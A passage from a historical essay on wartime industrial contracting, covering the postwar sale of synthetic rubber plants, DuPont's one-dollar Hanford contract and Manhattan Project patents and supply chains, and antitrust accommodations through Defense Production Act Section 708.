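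By May 1954 the commission had received proposals from 35 prospective buyers, and it then negotiated with them for seven months. In January 1955 it recommended the sale of plants that could make 689,600 tons of GR-S and 90,000 tons of butyl a year. The timing was good for the government. In February, Firestone (1955) reported that natural rubber had risen from 20 to 28 cents a pound over the year, while synthetic had stayed at 23. The government sold 24 of the plants at once, a sale that TIME's *The Government Is Getting Out of Business* called the government's biggest single step to stop competing with private companies.

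In 1953 TIME reported an asking price of $350 million for 28 plants, about $200 million less than they had cost to build. When the first contracts were signed, TIME put the book value of 27 plants, meaning their cost minus accumulated depreciation, at $160 million. The commission said its prices covered about 99 percent of the cost of replacing the plants, after allowing for their age and obsolescence.

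Most of the plants went to the companies that were already running them:

- **GR-S:** Most plants attracted a single bid, from their operator. In Los Angeles a second bidder, a Shell subsidiary, won the plant, and TIME reported that nobody bid for a small one at Institute, West Virginia. Firestone agreed to buy the plants it ran in Akron and Lake Charles. General Tire's bid was too low for the commission, and no other operator made an offer for that plant.
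- **Butadiene:** Fifteen companies bid for eight plants, and the previous operators won all but one. Goodrich-Gulf and Texas-U.S. Chemical jointly bought the largest, at Port Neches, Texas.
- **Butyl:** Only Standard Oil and its affiliates bid.

Solo suspected that the operators might have agreed not to bid against one another, but he had no direct evidence. He blamed patents more. Companies had built their own patented processes into the government's plants and announced that they would demand royalties from new owners. Standard listed 163 patents on butyl alone. The commission sent these claims to prospective buyers without saying which were valid.

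Patents do not fully explain who bid for the plants. According to Steelman's report, anyone who bought a GR-S plant could use the technology already in it without paying royalties, yet almost no outsiders bid for those plants. Several chemical companies bid for butadiene plants even though buyers of those plants did face royalties. A chemical company could find other uses for butadiene, but it would have had to sell its GR-S largely to the tire makers that owned the competing plants.

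The government did not renew the companies' research contracts after the sale. The National Science Foundation took over the university research, and a commission recommended ending it in June 1956 in favor of more basic work on large molecules. In August 1957 Firestone bought the Akron test laboratory for about $760,000.

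## 1942–1943: How companies were brought into the atomic bomb project

The rubber companies could copy a material that Germany was already making, but in 1942 nobody had produced either of the two possible materials for an atomic bomb in any quantity. One was uranium-235, a lighter form of uranium that makes up less than 1 percent of the natural metal. The other was plutonium, which forms from uranium during a nuclear chain reaction in a reactor, then called a pile.

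Universities had done most of the early research under contracts with the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a wartime agency led by the engineer Vannevar Bush. In June 1942 the Army's Corps of Engineers took charge of the plutonium work to prepare for large-scale production, according to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. The scientists had little idea how to design a factory. Crawford Greenewalt, a DuPont chemical engineer who later became the company's president, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* that the Chicago scientists "had not the remotest concept of what was involved".

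Some companies were already helping. In early 1942 M. W. Kellogg began studying gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through a porous barrier that lets uranium-235 through slightly faster. Kellogg's secret offshoot, Kellex, designed the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Union Carbide operated it. Tennessee Eastman ran the electromagnetic plant nearby. In April 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the plutonium research at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, asked his old friend Edward Mallinckrodt to have his chemical company supply extremely pure uranium compounds.

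Some of the project's uranium ore came from Edgar Sengier, a Belgian mining executive who had shipped about 1,250 metric tons of it from the Congo to Staten Island. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he wrote to the State Department about the ore in the spring of 1942 and got no answer for months. An Army officer met him on 18 September, the day after General Groves took over the project, and immediately bought the whole stock.

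### Recruiting DuPont

In August 1942, Compton first suggested DuPont for a pilot plant to separate plutonium from used uranium. Around the same time, the company lent chemical engineers to the University of Chicago, knowing only that the work had great military importance. On 3 October, DuPont agreed to design and build the separation plant.

Groves wanted DuPont to do much more. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, he writes that he thought it was the only firm able to handle all phases of the plutonium effort. Stone & Webster, the engineering company already working on the project, was overburdened and far outside its field. DuPont designed and built its own factories, and during World War I it had built a gunpowder plant in Tennessee and a town for 30,000 workers. To draw DuPont in further, Groves asked it to appraise the reactor project and put three of its staff on a committee reviewing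 the work, according to Atomic Archive's *DuPont Joins the Team*.

On 31 October he asked DuPont to take over the whole plutonium effort. Its managers had reasons to hesitate. Nobody had yet achieved a chain reaction, and the company was short of technical staff. Greenewalt recalled that they had no assurance that a reactor would run at high power, that anyone could separate the plutonium, or that the metal would make a bomb. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, compared the job to building a perpetual motion machine. He also feared an accident that might devastate the surrounding area.

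DuPont sent some of its best engineers to Chicago for a week to review the research. On 10 November Groves and Compton met the company's executives in Wilmington, Delaware. Groves told them that President Roosevelt considered the project of the utmost importance. The executives replied that they had found no assurance of success. According to OSTI, they thought regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely, even if every favorable assumption proved right. Groves was encouraged that they had not refused outright.

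Groves issued DuPont a letter of intent on 1 December 1942. The next day, Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. DuPont's Crawford Greenewalt saw it but did not think the company's decision had depended on it. If the experiment had failed, he said, the scientists would have found some way to try again.

The popular story that DuPont's president, Carpenter, agreed to take part only after a telephone call from Roosevelt is doubtful, although the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History repeats it. Carpenter recalled that Groves had passed on Roosevelt's wishes, and the Department of Energy's history describes the negotiations in detail without mentioning a call.

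### The one-dollar contract

DuPont began work under the letter of intent. The parties signed the full contract eleven months later, on 6 November 1943, after construction of the first large reactor had begun at Hanford, Washington. They made the contract effective from 3 October 1942. The Aerospace Corporation's *Authority Review* (1985), a study of who should clean up contaminated factories, reproduces parts of the contract.

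DuPont's contract described a plant for making "a secret product". Officials estimated that the plant would cost about $329 million to design, build and equip, about $1 million to train staff for and about $45 million to run for the first year. DuPont's fee was one dollar, whereas a fee of 1 percent of the construction estimate would have been $3.3 million.

These were the main clauses that moved risk from DuPont to the government:

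| Clause | What it provided | Risk the government took on |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs** | The government paid for all the work | Overspending, or a plant that never worked |
| **Technical data** | DuPont relied on data from the government and its scientists, and did not answer for errors in them | Mistakes in the physics |
| **Indemnity** | The government covered losses, injuries, deaths and property damage, and took over any lawsuits | A disaster and the claims after it |
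| **War powers** | The terms applied regardless of other laws on government contracts | A later challenge to such unusual terms |

The indemnity covered delay and failure as well as accidents, even if a DuPont employee was at fault. The only exception was for bad faith or willful misconduct by a senior corporate officer, such as the president or treasurer, which the government had to prove. The Secretary of War formally found that DuPont would have been unwilling to take the risks without the indemnity. DuPont also wanted President Roosevelt's personal approval. According to Groves's memoir, Bush wrote Roosevelt a letter explaining that the government would assume responsibility for the unusual hazards, Roosevelt initialed it, and DuPont received a photostat.

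DuPont asked for so much protection but so little money because it feared another "merchants of death" accusation. It had made 40 percent of the Allies' gunpowder in World War I, and Carpenter recalled that critics had accused it of inciting the war for profit. He told Groves that DuPont wanted no fee and no patent rights, so the Army drafted a new letter of intent on those terms. Groves wrote that the one-dollar fee was included for "purely legal reasons".

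Another clause, which may reflect the same fear, let DuPont show government investigators the contract and the record of its negotiation unless the Secretary of War personally decided that disclosure would harm the war effort or national defense. DuPont could have used these documents to respond if Congress had again asked what the company earned from a war.

DuPont took the unusual step of refusing to keep any rights to inventions from Hanford, or even to take responsibility for reporting them, according to Manhattan District (1946), the official history of the project's patent work. It also insisted that someone from the University of Chicago certify that each invention came from a DuPont employee. Its other contracts for the project had standard patent clauses.

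But DuPont kept its existing patents, secret processes and know-how, and licensed them to the government for free, only for use at that plant and only for national defense. The government could not transfer the license to anyone who later acquired the plant. In the rubber program, by contrast, a company that received technical information from the pool had to share its own with the other operators.

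Carpenter also said that DuPont did not intend to keep working on atomic weapons after the war. In September 1945 the company asked Groves to find a replacement and promised to stay only until 31 October 1946. Groves called this "most unfortunate", and the Secretary of War pleaded with Carpenter, who politely declined. General Electric took over in 1946. In its termination notice, the Army described DuPont's withdrawal as part of the original plan, though it expected some of the company's staff to stay for a while to help.

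The government took years to close the contract and pay the dollar. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported the payment just after DuPont had agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb on the same terms. Before DuPont agreed, Greenewalt, by then its president, had insisted on a letter from President Truman confirming that the project was important to national security.

### Terms for the other contractors

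DuPont chose to refuse a profit; the Army did not require it to. According to the Manhattan District, DuPont also built the pilot plant at Oak Ridge without profit. The University of Chicago's contract of April 1943 had the same indemnity and war powers clauses as DuPont's.

The fees of the other large contractors are harder to trace. The National Archives' *RG 326*, a guide to the contract files, lists material on Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman, Kellex and the University of California, but it warns of significant gaps where officials removed papers during declassification. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview Part 3*, Kenneth Nichols, the officer who ran the project under Groves, said that he signed contracts worth more than $5 million and Groves approved them, while his subordinates signed smaller ones and he approved those. This rule became formal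 only in 1944.

A contract with the Harshaw Chemical Company of Cleveland survives in documents that Williams (1994), an Energy Department official, sent to nuclear regulators. Its terms were much closer to those of an ordinary purchase. In 1944 Harshaw agreed to make uranium hexafluoride, the gas that the diffusion plant needed. The government supplied the uranium, paid $199,872 for designing and equipping the plant, and then paid by the pound:

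| Starting material | Expected output | Price per pound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uranium tetrafluoride** | 60,000 pounds | $0.95 | $57,000 |
| **Uranium dioxide** | 115,000 pounds | $1.35 | $155,250 |

Harshaw would profit if its costs stayed below the price and lose money if they rose above it. The Army could make Harshaw rework a bad batch at Harshaw's expense. If Harshaw was late without a good excuse, the government could buy elsewhere and charge it the difference. DuPont faced none of these risks, which makes sense because Harshaw was a chemical manufacturer making a chemical to a specification, whereas DuPont was building a kind of factory that had never existed.

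Smaller subcontractors had weaker protection in practice. In 1943 and 1944 DuPont and the University of Chicago hired machine shops and metalworks to shape uranium, often on weekends when the factories were closed. The Aerospace Corporation found that the university's subcontracts passed on the indemnity by referring to the main contract, which was secret, so the subcontractors could not read it. For DuPont's subcontractors, the indemnity was only implied. The buyers placed orders before they could disclose the hazards, and sometimes never discussed them. Staff from the Metallurgical Laboratory tested the air in the shops, and DuPont arranged medical examinations.

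### Patents filed in secret

Officials on the bomb project tried to secure patents for the government before private firms could own them, whereas in 1917 the government had to threaten owners who already held the patents aircraft makers needed. Early "long-form" contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) let contractors keep their inventions and gave the government only a license to use them for defense. In the summer of 1942, Roosevelt ordered that patents be used to give the government as much control of the project as possible. Officials then renegotiated those contracts into a "short form" that let the government decide who owned each invention, and they applied the change retroactively.

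The Army later matched its patent terms to the kind of work:

| Work | Who owned new inventions | What the contractor was sure to keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard goods, or goods made to the project's specifications** | The contractor | Its own inventions |
| **Production with some development** | The government decided | A license outside atomic energy, which it shared only with the government and could sublicense |
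| **Production with research** | The government decided | A nonexclusive license outside atomic energy |
| **Research** | The government decided | Nothing |

Under these rules, companies that ran plants, such as Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman, would normally have kept some commercial rights, while a university doing only research would have been guaranteed none. The government could be more generous if an invention came from a contractor's earlier know-how. General Electric at first insisted on owning any invention unimportant to the project, but later accepted the standard terms in its research and development contracts.

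The Army also settled who would pay if a contractor infringed someone else's patent. A company selling its usual product had to protect the government against claims. If a company was making something to the project's design and had no time to check for patents, the government took on the liability. In World War I, aircraft builders often had to bear that cost themselves.

Captain Robert Lavender of the Navy ran the patent office inside the project. Its system worked as follows:

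1. Invention reporters at the laboratories and plants, usually scientists or engineers, wrote up new ideas.
2. The central office in Washington searched earlier patents and decided whether to apply.
3. Patent attorneys in the field prepared the application, and the inventor signed it and assigned the invention to the government.
4. The Patent Office put nearly all the applications under secrecy orders. It kept the most sensitive ones in separate safes.

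A contractor could not receive its final payment until someone qualified had checked its laboratory notebooks for unreported inventions. Lavender's staff examined 6,305 notebooks.

In *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, counts more than 5,600 reported inventions in 493 technical classes and writes that they led to about 2,100 patent applications. According to the Manhattan District history, however, officials had approved 2,100 inventions for filing by the end of 1946 but had filed about 1,250 applications in the United States and about 500 in England and Canada.

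Wellerstein argues that the patent program was partly meant to stop scientists and contractors from using patents to influence government policy. Leo Szilard, who invented the reactor with Fermi, had tried to use his patent rights to gain a say in how the project was run. Groves told him to sign them over or leave, and Szilard signed them over.

The government had more trouble with inventions that came before its contracts. Glenn Seaborg's group at the University of California did most of its basic plutonium chemistry before it had an OSRD contract. The inventors, the university and Bush all wanted the patents, and the dispute lasted about a decade. In 1955 the government paid the inventors $100,000 each. Fermi also held an earlier patent on slowing neutrons, a process that reactors used, and argued with officials over royalties, according to *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay*.

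The patents also created a security problem because the Army practiced compartmentalization, while a patent application had to explain an invention clearly. Wellerstein told WVIA (2008) that some people saw the files as a major security risk after the war. The patent staff had tried to limit the danger by giving each field group access only to the work it needed. At a hearing in February 1946, the government publicly confirmed that it had filed applications on the bomb (Picker 2014). Wellerstein estimates that the Patent Office has since granted at least 500 of the wartime patents, including one on a method of checking nickel for corrosion, which it issued in 2004, nearly 59 years after the application.

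## 1943–1947: How the bomb contractors worked together

In 1943 nobody knew which method of making bomb material would work, so the Army paid for several at once and gave each its own group of contractors. Two of the plants, Y-12 and K-25, were at Oak Ridge.

| Plant | Research | Design | Construction | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hanford (plutonium)** | University of Chicago | DuPont | DuPont | DuPont |
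| **Y-12 (electromagnetic)** | University of California, Berkeley | Stone & Webster | Stone & Webster | Tennessee Eastman |
| **K-25 (gaseous diffusion)** | Columbia University | Kellex | J. A. Jones | Union Carbide |

A plaque transcribed in the Historical Marker Database describes K-25 as a backup in case Y-12 failed. The Army ended up running the two plants in sequence, with K-25 enriching the uranium partway and Y-12 completing the enrichment.

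### The chain behind the diffusion plant

A single pass through a diffusion barrier separates very little uranium-235, so K-25 repeated the step in 2,892 stages. In each stage, pumps drove uranium gas through a converter, a sealed metal cylinder containing the barrier. The slightly enriched gas went on to the next stage, and the depleted gas returned to the previous one. According to OSTI's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, President Roosevelt approved the project on 28 December 1942, at an estimated construction cost of $100 million, although nobody had yet made a satisfactory barrier.

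Kellex had a general layout by March 1943 but could not complete the design without knowing what the barrier would be. Columbia, Kellex and Union Carbide all ran large research programs on the problem and contributed to the solution, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. General Groves ordered construction to begin anyway, and the plant was a third complete before they had an answer. The builders started with the power station, partly because the government could sell it to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional public power company, if diffusion failed.

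Groves also chose some of the suppliers himself. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he and his aides went to Detroit on 2 April 1943 to ask K. T. Keller, the president of Chrysler, to make the converters. The converters had to resist corrosion, which nickel does, but Kenneth Nichols recalled that making them of solid nickel would have taken more of the metal than existed in the world. Chrysler proposed plating steel with a thin layer of nickel, which would use about a thousandth as much. Kellex and the Columbia scientists opposed the idea, but Chrysler went ahead and had a working method within two months, according to the museum.

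According to the K-25 History Center's *Cold War Expansion*, Houdaille-Hershey made barrier material in Decatur, Illinois, and sent it to Detroit, where Chrysler assembled it into converters. Allis-Chalmers made the pumps and motors. J. A. Jones and more than 60 subcontractors put up the buildings under Kellex's supervision. Union Carbide, which would operate the plant, had a general manager for it from 1943. The plant began production in February 1945 with the finished stages while work continued on the rest.

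Kellex wrote the design and supervised the builders, so it controlled most of the technical handovers. But it did not have final authority over the converters, and the Army decided which firms took part and when they had to start. None of the suppliers had to bargain with the others over patents or prices.

### Secrecy and borrowed staff

The Army practiced compartmentalization, limiting each worker or firm to the information its task required. People could arrive for their first day at K-25 without knowing what the job was, according to the National Park Service's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. The rule also applied to senior specialists. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock’s Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist, recalled that in 1942 he worked out how to produce heavy water without learning what it was for. That November, Crawford Greenewalt, who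 led DuPont's technical work on plutonium, finally told Babcock and a few colleagues that the company might make a new element by the pound.

The National Labor Relations Board normally held public hearings when a union petitioned to represent a workforce, but hearings about Manhattan Project workers could have revealed classified information. According to the Manhattan District history, the board agreed to suspend action on some petitions, and officials persuaded unions to withdraw others.

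Yet the factories could not have worked if scientists and engineers had stayed in their own organizations. Arthur Compton assigned the Chicago physicist John Wheeler to DuPont to transfer knowledge, Wheeler says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Wheeler’s Interview (1986)*. Greenewalt and Babcock traveled from DuPont to Chicago. At Oak Ridge, a group of about 100 people developed Hanford's method of extracting plutonium. Their leader, Oswald Greager, told the museum that the group was made up of DuPont employees, people hired by the Chicago laboratory and soldiers with technical training. Another technically trained soldier, from the Army's Special Engineer Detachment, worked on the K-25 barrier.

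The Army also took staff from companies outside the project. It borrowed electricians from their employers for 90 days at a time. When it ran short of machinists and toolmakers, the War Manpower Commission forced other firms to release them, even if those firms protested and were doing urgent war work.

The scientists and engineers did not always get on. Wheeler found the DuPont people agreeable and thought only a few of the Chicago physicists wanted to keep engineers out. Babcock also played down the friction and associated it mostly with young scientists with new doctorates. Both men had worked closely with the other side, so they may have seen less hostility than others. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Meet DuPont*, the physicist Herbert Anderson said some academics were very suspicious of big companies.

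The contractors could learn some of what the plants needed only by making things. Hanford's reactors used short uranium cylinders called slugs, which had to be sealed in aluminum cans to protect them from the cooling water. The Chicago laboratory had tried a design with air pockets at the ends, but the cans leaked and did not carry heat properly. At Hanford, DuPont first used hydraulic presses to push the slugs into cans of molten metal, and only a few percent were usable. In August 1944 the staff lowered the metal's temperature by 60 degrees Fahrenheit, and the usable share rose above 75 percent. The next month they abandoned the presses and assembled the cans by hand under the molten metal. With later refinements, this raised the share to almost 90 percent, according to the Manhattan District history.

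### The spare channels at Hanford

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction continues only if enough neutrons survive, and everything else in the reactor absorbs some of them. A Hanford reactor was a large graphite block with aluminum tubes running through it. The tubes held the uranium slugs, and river water flowed past to cool them. Babcock said the total surplus of neutrons was about 2 percent, before allowing for the water and other absorbing materials. Adding tubes made room for more uranium, which increased the surplus.

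DuPont had started with a helium-cooled reactor, but in February 1943 Greenewalt reluctantly accepted that Chicago's water-cooled version was better, according to OSTI, and Chicago's became the basic design. It had about 1,500 tubes. Alvin Weinberg, who worked on it under the physicist Eugene Wigner, explains in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Weinberg, 2004) that uranium was very scarce when they began, and that Compton had told them to manage with 200 tons. More uranium was available by the time DuPont took over.

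DuPont built the reactor with 2,004 tubes. The participants disagreed about who deserved the credit:

| Source | Who was responsible for the extra tubes |
|---|---|
| **Babcock** | He and Wheeler pressed for them, and George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, took the matter up |
| **Graves** | Chicago asked for more tubes, and DuPont added a 10 percent margin |
| **Weinberg, citing others** | Enrico Fermi suggested them, and Graves made the decision |
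| **Bankoff, a veteran of the project** | Hood Worthington, DuPont's head of design, required one-third extra capacity |

These accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *George Graves's Interview*, Graves seems to describe only the last part of the increase. If DuPont added 10 percent and ended with 2,004 tubes, Chicago must already have been asking for about 1,820. *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Bankoff, 2004) attributes to Worthington a one-third margin, which matches the whole increase from 1,500 to 2,004.

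Babcock gave the fullest account of how the company made the decision. He and Wheeler raised the issue at weekly meetings but heard that other work was more urgent. By the time they got a decision, the manufacturers had almost finished the heavy blocks that would shield the workers from radiation. The tubes had to pass through these blocks, and boring more holes at Hanford would have been impractical. One Saturday, Graves and Babcock put the case to DuPont's manufacturing managers. The managers were only half convinced, but they agreed to ask the suppliers how much time the change would take. The suppliers said a week, and the managers accepted that.

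The extra tubes also made a difficult order larger. The three reactors needed more than 6,000 tubes, each 44 feet long and made to very close tolerances. The Aluminum Company of America took seven months to learn to produce them in quantity. Bankoff recalls that the only machine long enough was making wing parts for bombers. Three scientists from Chicago had to convince the company that they had a government order to interrupt that work.

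The popular story is that cautious engineers overruled confident physicists. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says DuPont installed the tubes despite objections from scientists who thought this too cautious. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room* reproduces a poem by Graves's colleagues in which he demands "stuff to spare" because the "longhairs", meaning the scientists, might have made a mistake.

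Wigner wanted to make plutonium quickly and crudely, and he considered DuPont unnecessarily slow. The evidence that the physicists as a group opposed the extra tubes is weaker. Wheeler, a Chicago physicist, argued for them, and Fermi may have suggested them. According to Graves, DuPont's own chief engineer had announced that he would accept no more design changes. The resistance Babcock remembered came from DuPont's manufacturing managers, with whom he was unpopular for weeks because he had cost them time.

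### What happened when the reactor started

The first reactor started on 26 September 1944 with 901 of its tubes loaded. Within hours of reaching higher power, it began to shut itself down. Then it recovered, and from this Wheeler realized that a neutron-absorbing substance was building up while the reactor ran and disappearing while it was off.

Wheeler had already considered that a product of splitting uranium might do this. He had calculated that such a substance would cause serious trouble only if it captured neutrons about three times as readily as any known material. He and Babcock had visited the test reactor at Oak Ridge to look for signs of such a substance, but its operators had not calibrated their instruments well enough to tell. Sending people between sites had let them take the question to the right laboratory, but Babcock decided not to press the operators for better data because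 he wanted to stay on good terms.

At Hanford the physicists picked three possible pairs of decay products and divided into teams to calculate how each would behave. The pair that fit was iodine-135 and xenon-135. Splitting uranium produces the iodine, which turns into xenon over several hours. The xenon absorbs neutrons about 70 times as strongly as any previously known substance. If the reactor stays off long enough, most of the xenon decays and the reaction can start again.

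With 901 tubes loaded, the reactor could run continuously at only about 3 megawatts, far below its design power of 250. The physicists predicted that it would reach 94 megawatts with 1,600 tubes and 216 with all 2,004. They expected the rest of the increase to come gradually, as the reactor destroyed impurities that absorbed neutrons and as plutonium built up and split as well. The reactor reached its full rated power in early 1945, and the Manhattan District history calls the predictions remarkably accurate.

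Judging by these figures, the reactor would probably have run without the spare channels, but with only 1,500 tubes it would have run at less than 94 megawatts at first. Babcock guessed that it would have made 100 grams of plutonium a day instead of the planned 250. Many accounts are therefore probably wrong to claim that the reactor would not have run without the spare channels, which Greenewalt said had saved the project. The lost output would still have been serious, because the Army used Hanford's plutonium in the first atomic test and in the Nagasaki bomb, and it would have had to wait longer for both.

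It is also uncertain how much DuPont foresaw. The Army's history says that the designers added tubes in case unknown neutron absorbers formed, but it was written in 1946, after the xenon problem was known. Babcock told the managers mainly about ordinary losses, such as instruments and safety rods that took up more room than planned. DuPont had not predicted xenon, but it had left a margin for error, which required extra uranium and aluminum and caused about a week's delay.

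### Cost, workers and first output

K-25 cost $500 million, five times the estimate of December 1942, and employed 12,000 workers. Hanford cost about $350 million, according to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, close to the $329 million estimate in DuPont's contract. The two plants accounted for almost two-fifths of the bomb's wartime cost of $2.2 billion. As an old man, Wheeler remembered some 50,000 people eating together in a huge dining hall during Hanford's construction, an impression that gives only a rough idea of the scale.

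DuPont took the first irradiated slugs out of the reactor on Christmas Day 1944 and had purified plutonium by the end of January 1945. K-25 started producing enriched uranium in February 1945. A further delay of six months could have made both the plutonium and the uranium irrelevant to the war.

### Pooling, or one customer with many suppliers?

The bomb contractors did little pooling, and many of them were not rivals. Chrysler made cars, Kellex designed chemical plants and J. A. Jones was a builder. DuPont and Union Carbide were both large chemical companies, but DuPont made plutonium and Union Carbide enriched uranium, so neither needed the other's methods.

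When rivals worked on the same thing, they mostly filled separate orders. DuPont bought graphite from two companies because no others could make bars of the right size. It had two foundries cast the iron blocks that surrounded the graphite. Competitors in electrical machinery, such as Westinghouse and General Electric, supplied equipment for Y-12 without having to share a design or a patent.

The best evidence is a 1953 letter to Congress from the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that succeeded the Manhattan Project, which Ramey quotes in *Economy in Government Contracting*. The chairman wrote that competition within the program had been limited because each major activity had been in a single plant, so a contractor could compete only with its own past performance. If no two firms ran the same kind of plant, each contractor had few or no other firms to pool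 with.

The barrier research is the strongest counterexample, because three organizations contributed to one solution and must have shared technical knowledge to do so. But the three were a university, the plant's designer and its future operator, which needed one another to succeed and were not trying to sell competing barriers. The mixed teams at Oak Ridge and Hanford were similar. Knowledge moved between scientists and the company that would use it, and seldom between companies in the same business.

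DuPont also had little commercial position to protect. Anderson told Greenewalt that the company would surely go into nuclear energy after the war, since it knew more than anyone else. Greenewalt replied that it could make much more money from nylon stockings. But the rubber companies had a reason to hold back, because they expected to compete for tire sales as soon as the war ended.

The project was therefore mainly a division of labor among firms working for one customer, the Army. The firms did not need to trust one another, because the Army paid for everything, assigned the work and owned the result.

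### The contractors after the war

The reactors that General Electric took over from DuPont on 1 September 1946 were wearing out. Neutrons were making the graphite swell, which bent the tubes. DuPont had shut down the first reactor in March so that the three would not all wear out at the same time.

The Atomic Energy Commission took charge of the whole program in January 1947. It later told Congress that keeping the contractors was probably its most important administrative decision (Atomic Energy Commission, 1951). The commission thought that replacing them with government employees carried too great a risk of interrupting production. Many of the wartime contracts for running plants and laboratories were still essentially unchanged four years later. DuPont returned in 1950 to design, build and operate a new plutonium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina.

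The AEC saw that a company running a secret plant learned things its competitors could not, a drawback the Army had been able to ignore during the war. It tried to limit this advantage by bringing in more firms and declassifying what it could. It also hoped that contractors would eventually turn atomic energy into an ordinary private industry.

By the early 1960s, only about 7,000 of the more than 135,000 people in the program were AEC employees. Ramey, then an AEC commissioner, explains that the government decided what to do and contractors decided how to do it. He compares them to a board of directors and a manager. He concedes that contractors had no profit motive to save money, because the government covered their costs and paid them a fixed fee, but argues that they also had no reason to neglect safety.

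With new plants, General Electric and DuPont both made plutonium in the 1950s, and Goodyear joined Union Carbide in enriching uranium. The government now had more than one company doing the same job, so the AEC compared their costs and set up committees of its own staff and the contractors' accountants and engineers. The committees met at one plant after another to study how each company worked and find the less efficient operations. This was closer to pooling than most of what the firms had done during the war.

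Ramey credits this rivalry with much of the fall in costs, although as a commissioner he was defending his own agency's system. Better technology also helped. The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge needed about 5,000 workers by 1958 and roughly 2,600 a few years later.

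## 1940–2026: How antitrust law made room for cooperation among competitors

Few of the atomic bomb contractors had to make agreements with rivals, so they had little to fear from antitrust law. Companies in other war industries had more reason to worry, because from 1940 the government wanted competitors to meet, divide up orders and share scarce materials. Prosecutors would normally treat such conduct as a sign of conspiracy.

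### Clearance letters, postponed cases and certificates

In an April 1941 letter to the Office of Production Management, which was then in charge of defense production, Attorney General Robert Jackson set out how the Justice Department would clear companies' joint plans. If the office asked an industry to carry out a plan the department had cleared, the department would not prosecute companies that followed it in good faith. The department kept the right to ask a court to stop any plan that turned out to harm the public. Committees of businessmen could advise, but government officials had to make the decisions. Francis Biddle, Jackson's successor, gave the rubber companies a similar clearance that December.

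A clearance letter was only one department's promise about its own conduct, so a private company that thought the plan had injured it could still sue for three times its losses.

Antitrust cases already under way also kept executives and engineers busy with lawyers. On 20 March 1942, five days before Standard Oil settled its suit, President Roosevelt approved an arrangement between the Justice Department and the armed services. If the Secretary of War or Secretary of the Navy believed that an investigation or trial would seriously interfere with war production, the Attorney General would postpone it, and the president would settle any disagreement. In October Congress suspended the time limit for bringing antitrust cases so that companies could not escape prosecution because of the delay.

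Congress dealt with the weakness of the letters in June 1942, in a law meant mainly to help small manufacturers get war orders. The law let Donald Nelson, chairman of the War Production Board, certify that a joint action he had requested or approved in writing was necessary to the war. Once he did, neither the government nor a private company could bring an antitrust case over it. Nelson had to consult the Attorney General first but did not need his consent.

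### Section 708, step by step

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) describes the act as modeled on the emergency powers of World War II. Section 708 originally gave companies an exemption much like Nelson's certificates. In 1975 Congress replaced it with narrower protection and a much longer procedure.

The present procedure produces two documents. A voluntary agreement states the purpose of the cooperation and the general rules for it, and a plan of action sets out the specific methods that the members will use. The steps are:

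1. **Finding of need.** The president finds that conditions exist that may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to preparations for it.
2. **Delegation.** The president can hand the task to an official whom the Senate has confirmed. That official needs the Attorney General's approval before consulting companies, and the Attorney General must first consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).
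3. **Rules.** The agency in charge issues rules for making and carrying out agreements.
4. **Drafting.** A government official chairs the meetings, and representatives of the Justice Department and the FTC attend. The agency announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and keeps a full transcript.
5. **Review.** The agency certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chair, must then find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. Every plan of action needs the same certification and finding.
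6. **Monitoring.** Members keep records of their meetings and communications. The Justice Department and the FTC watch how they carry out the agreement, and the Attorney General can change or end it.
7. **Expiry.** An agreement or plan lapses after five years unless officials repeat the certification and the finding.

The first step is easy. President Trump's finding about munitions, made on 11 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register (2026), is two sentences long. It cites limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and other bottlenecks, and the memorandum delegates the authority to the Secretary of War. Officials told The Washington Times (2026) that the step would bring defense companies together in ways that could otherwise violate antitrust law. But the companies could not rely on the memorandum alone, because the later steps had not yet been taken.

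The Act also defines "national defense" broadly. Mehra explains that it covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, which can be "physical or cyber". She thinks presidents have stretched the Act too far and should use it mainly to secure essential materials, but she accepts that manufacturers can use voluntary agreements to plan for a future crisis.

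### A defense that companies have to prove

Section 708 gives much less protection than Nelson's certificates did, though lawyers and officials sometimes call it immunity. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary Agreements and Plans of Action For Preparedness Programs* (2023), the Act's only protection from the antitrust laws is the defense in subsection (j).

A company facing an antitrust case under federal law or a similar state law can argue in its defense that it was developing or carrying out an agreement under section 708. It has to prove that it obeyed the statute, the rules and the terms of the agreement. If it was carrying out a plan, it also has to prove that the plan covered the action and that the government actively supervised the work. The defense fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

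If three makers of rocket motors agreed under an approved plan to share test data and divide the work on a government order, the defense would protect both, but it would not protect an agreement on what to charge private customers. A 1942 certificate would have prevented a suit over an approved action, whereas today a company may have to prove its defense in court. The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute something it has just approved, so the defense probably matters most in suits by customers, excluded competitors and state governments.

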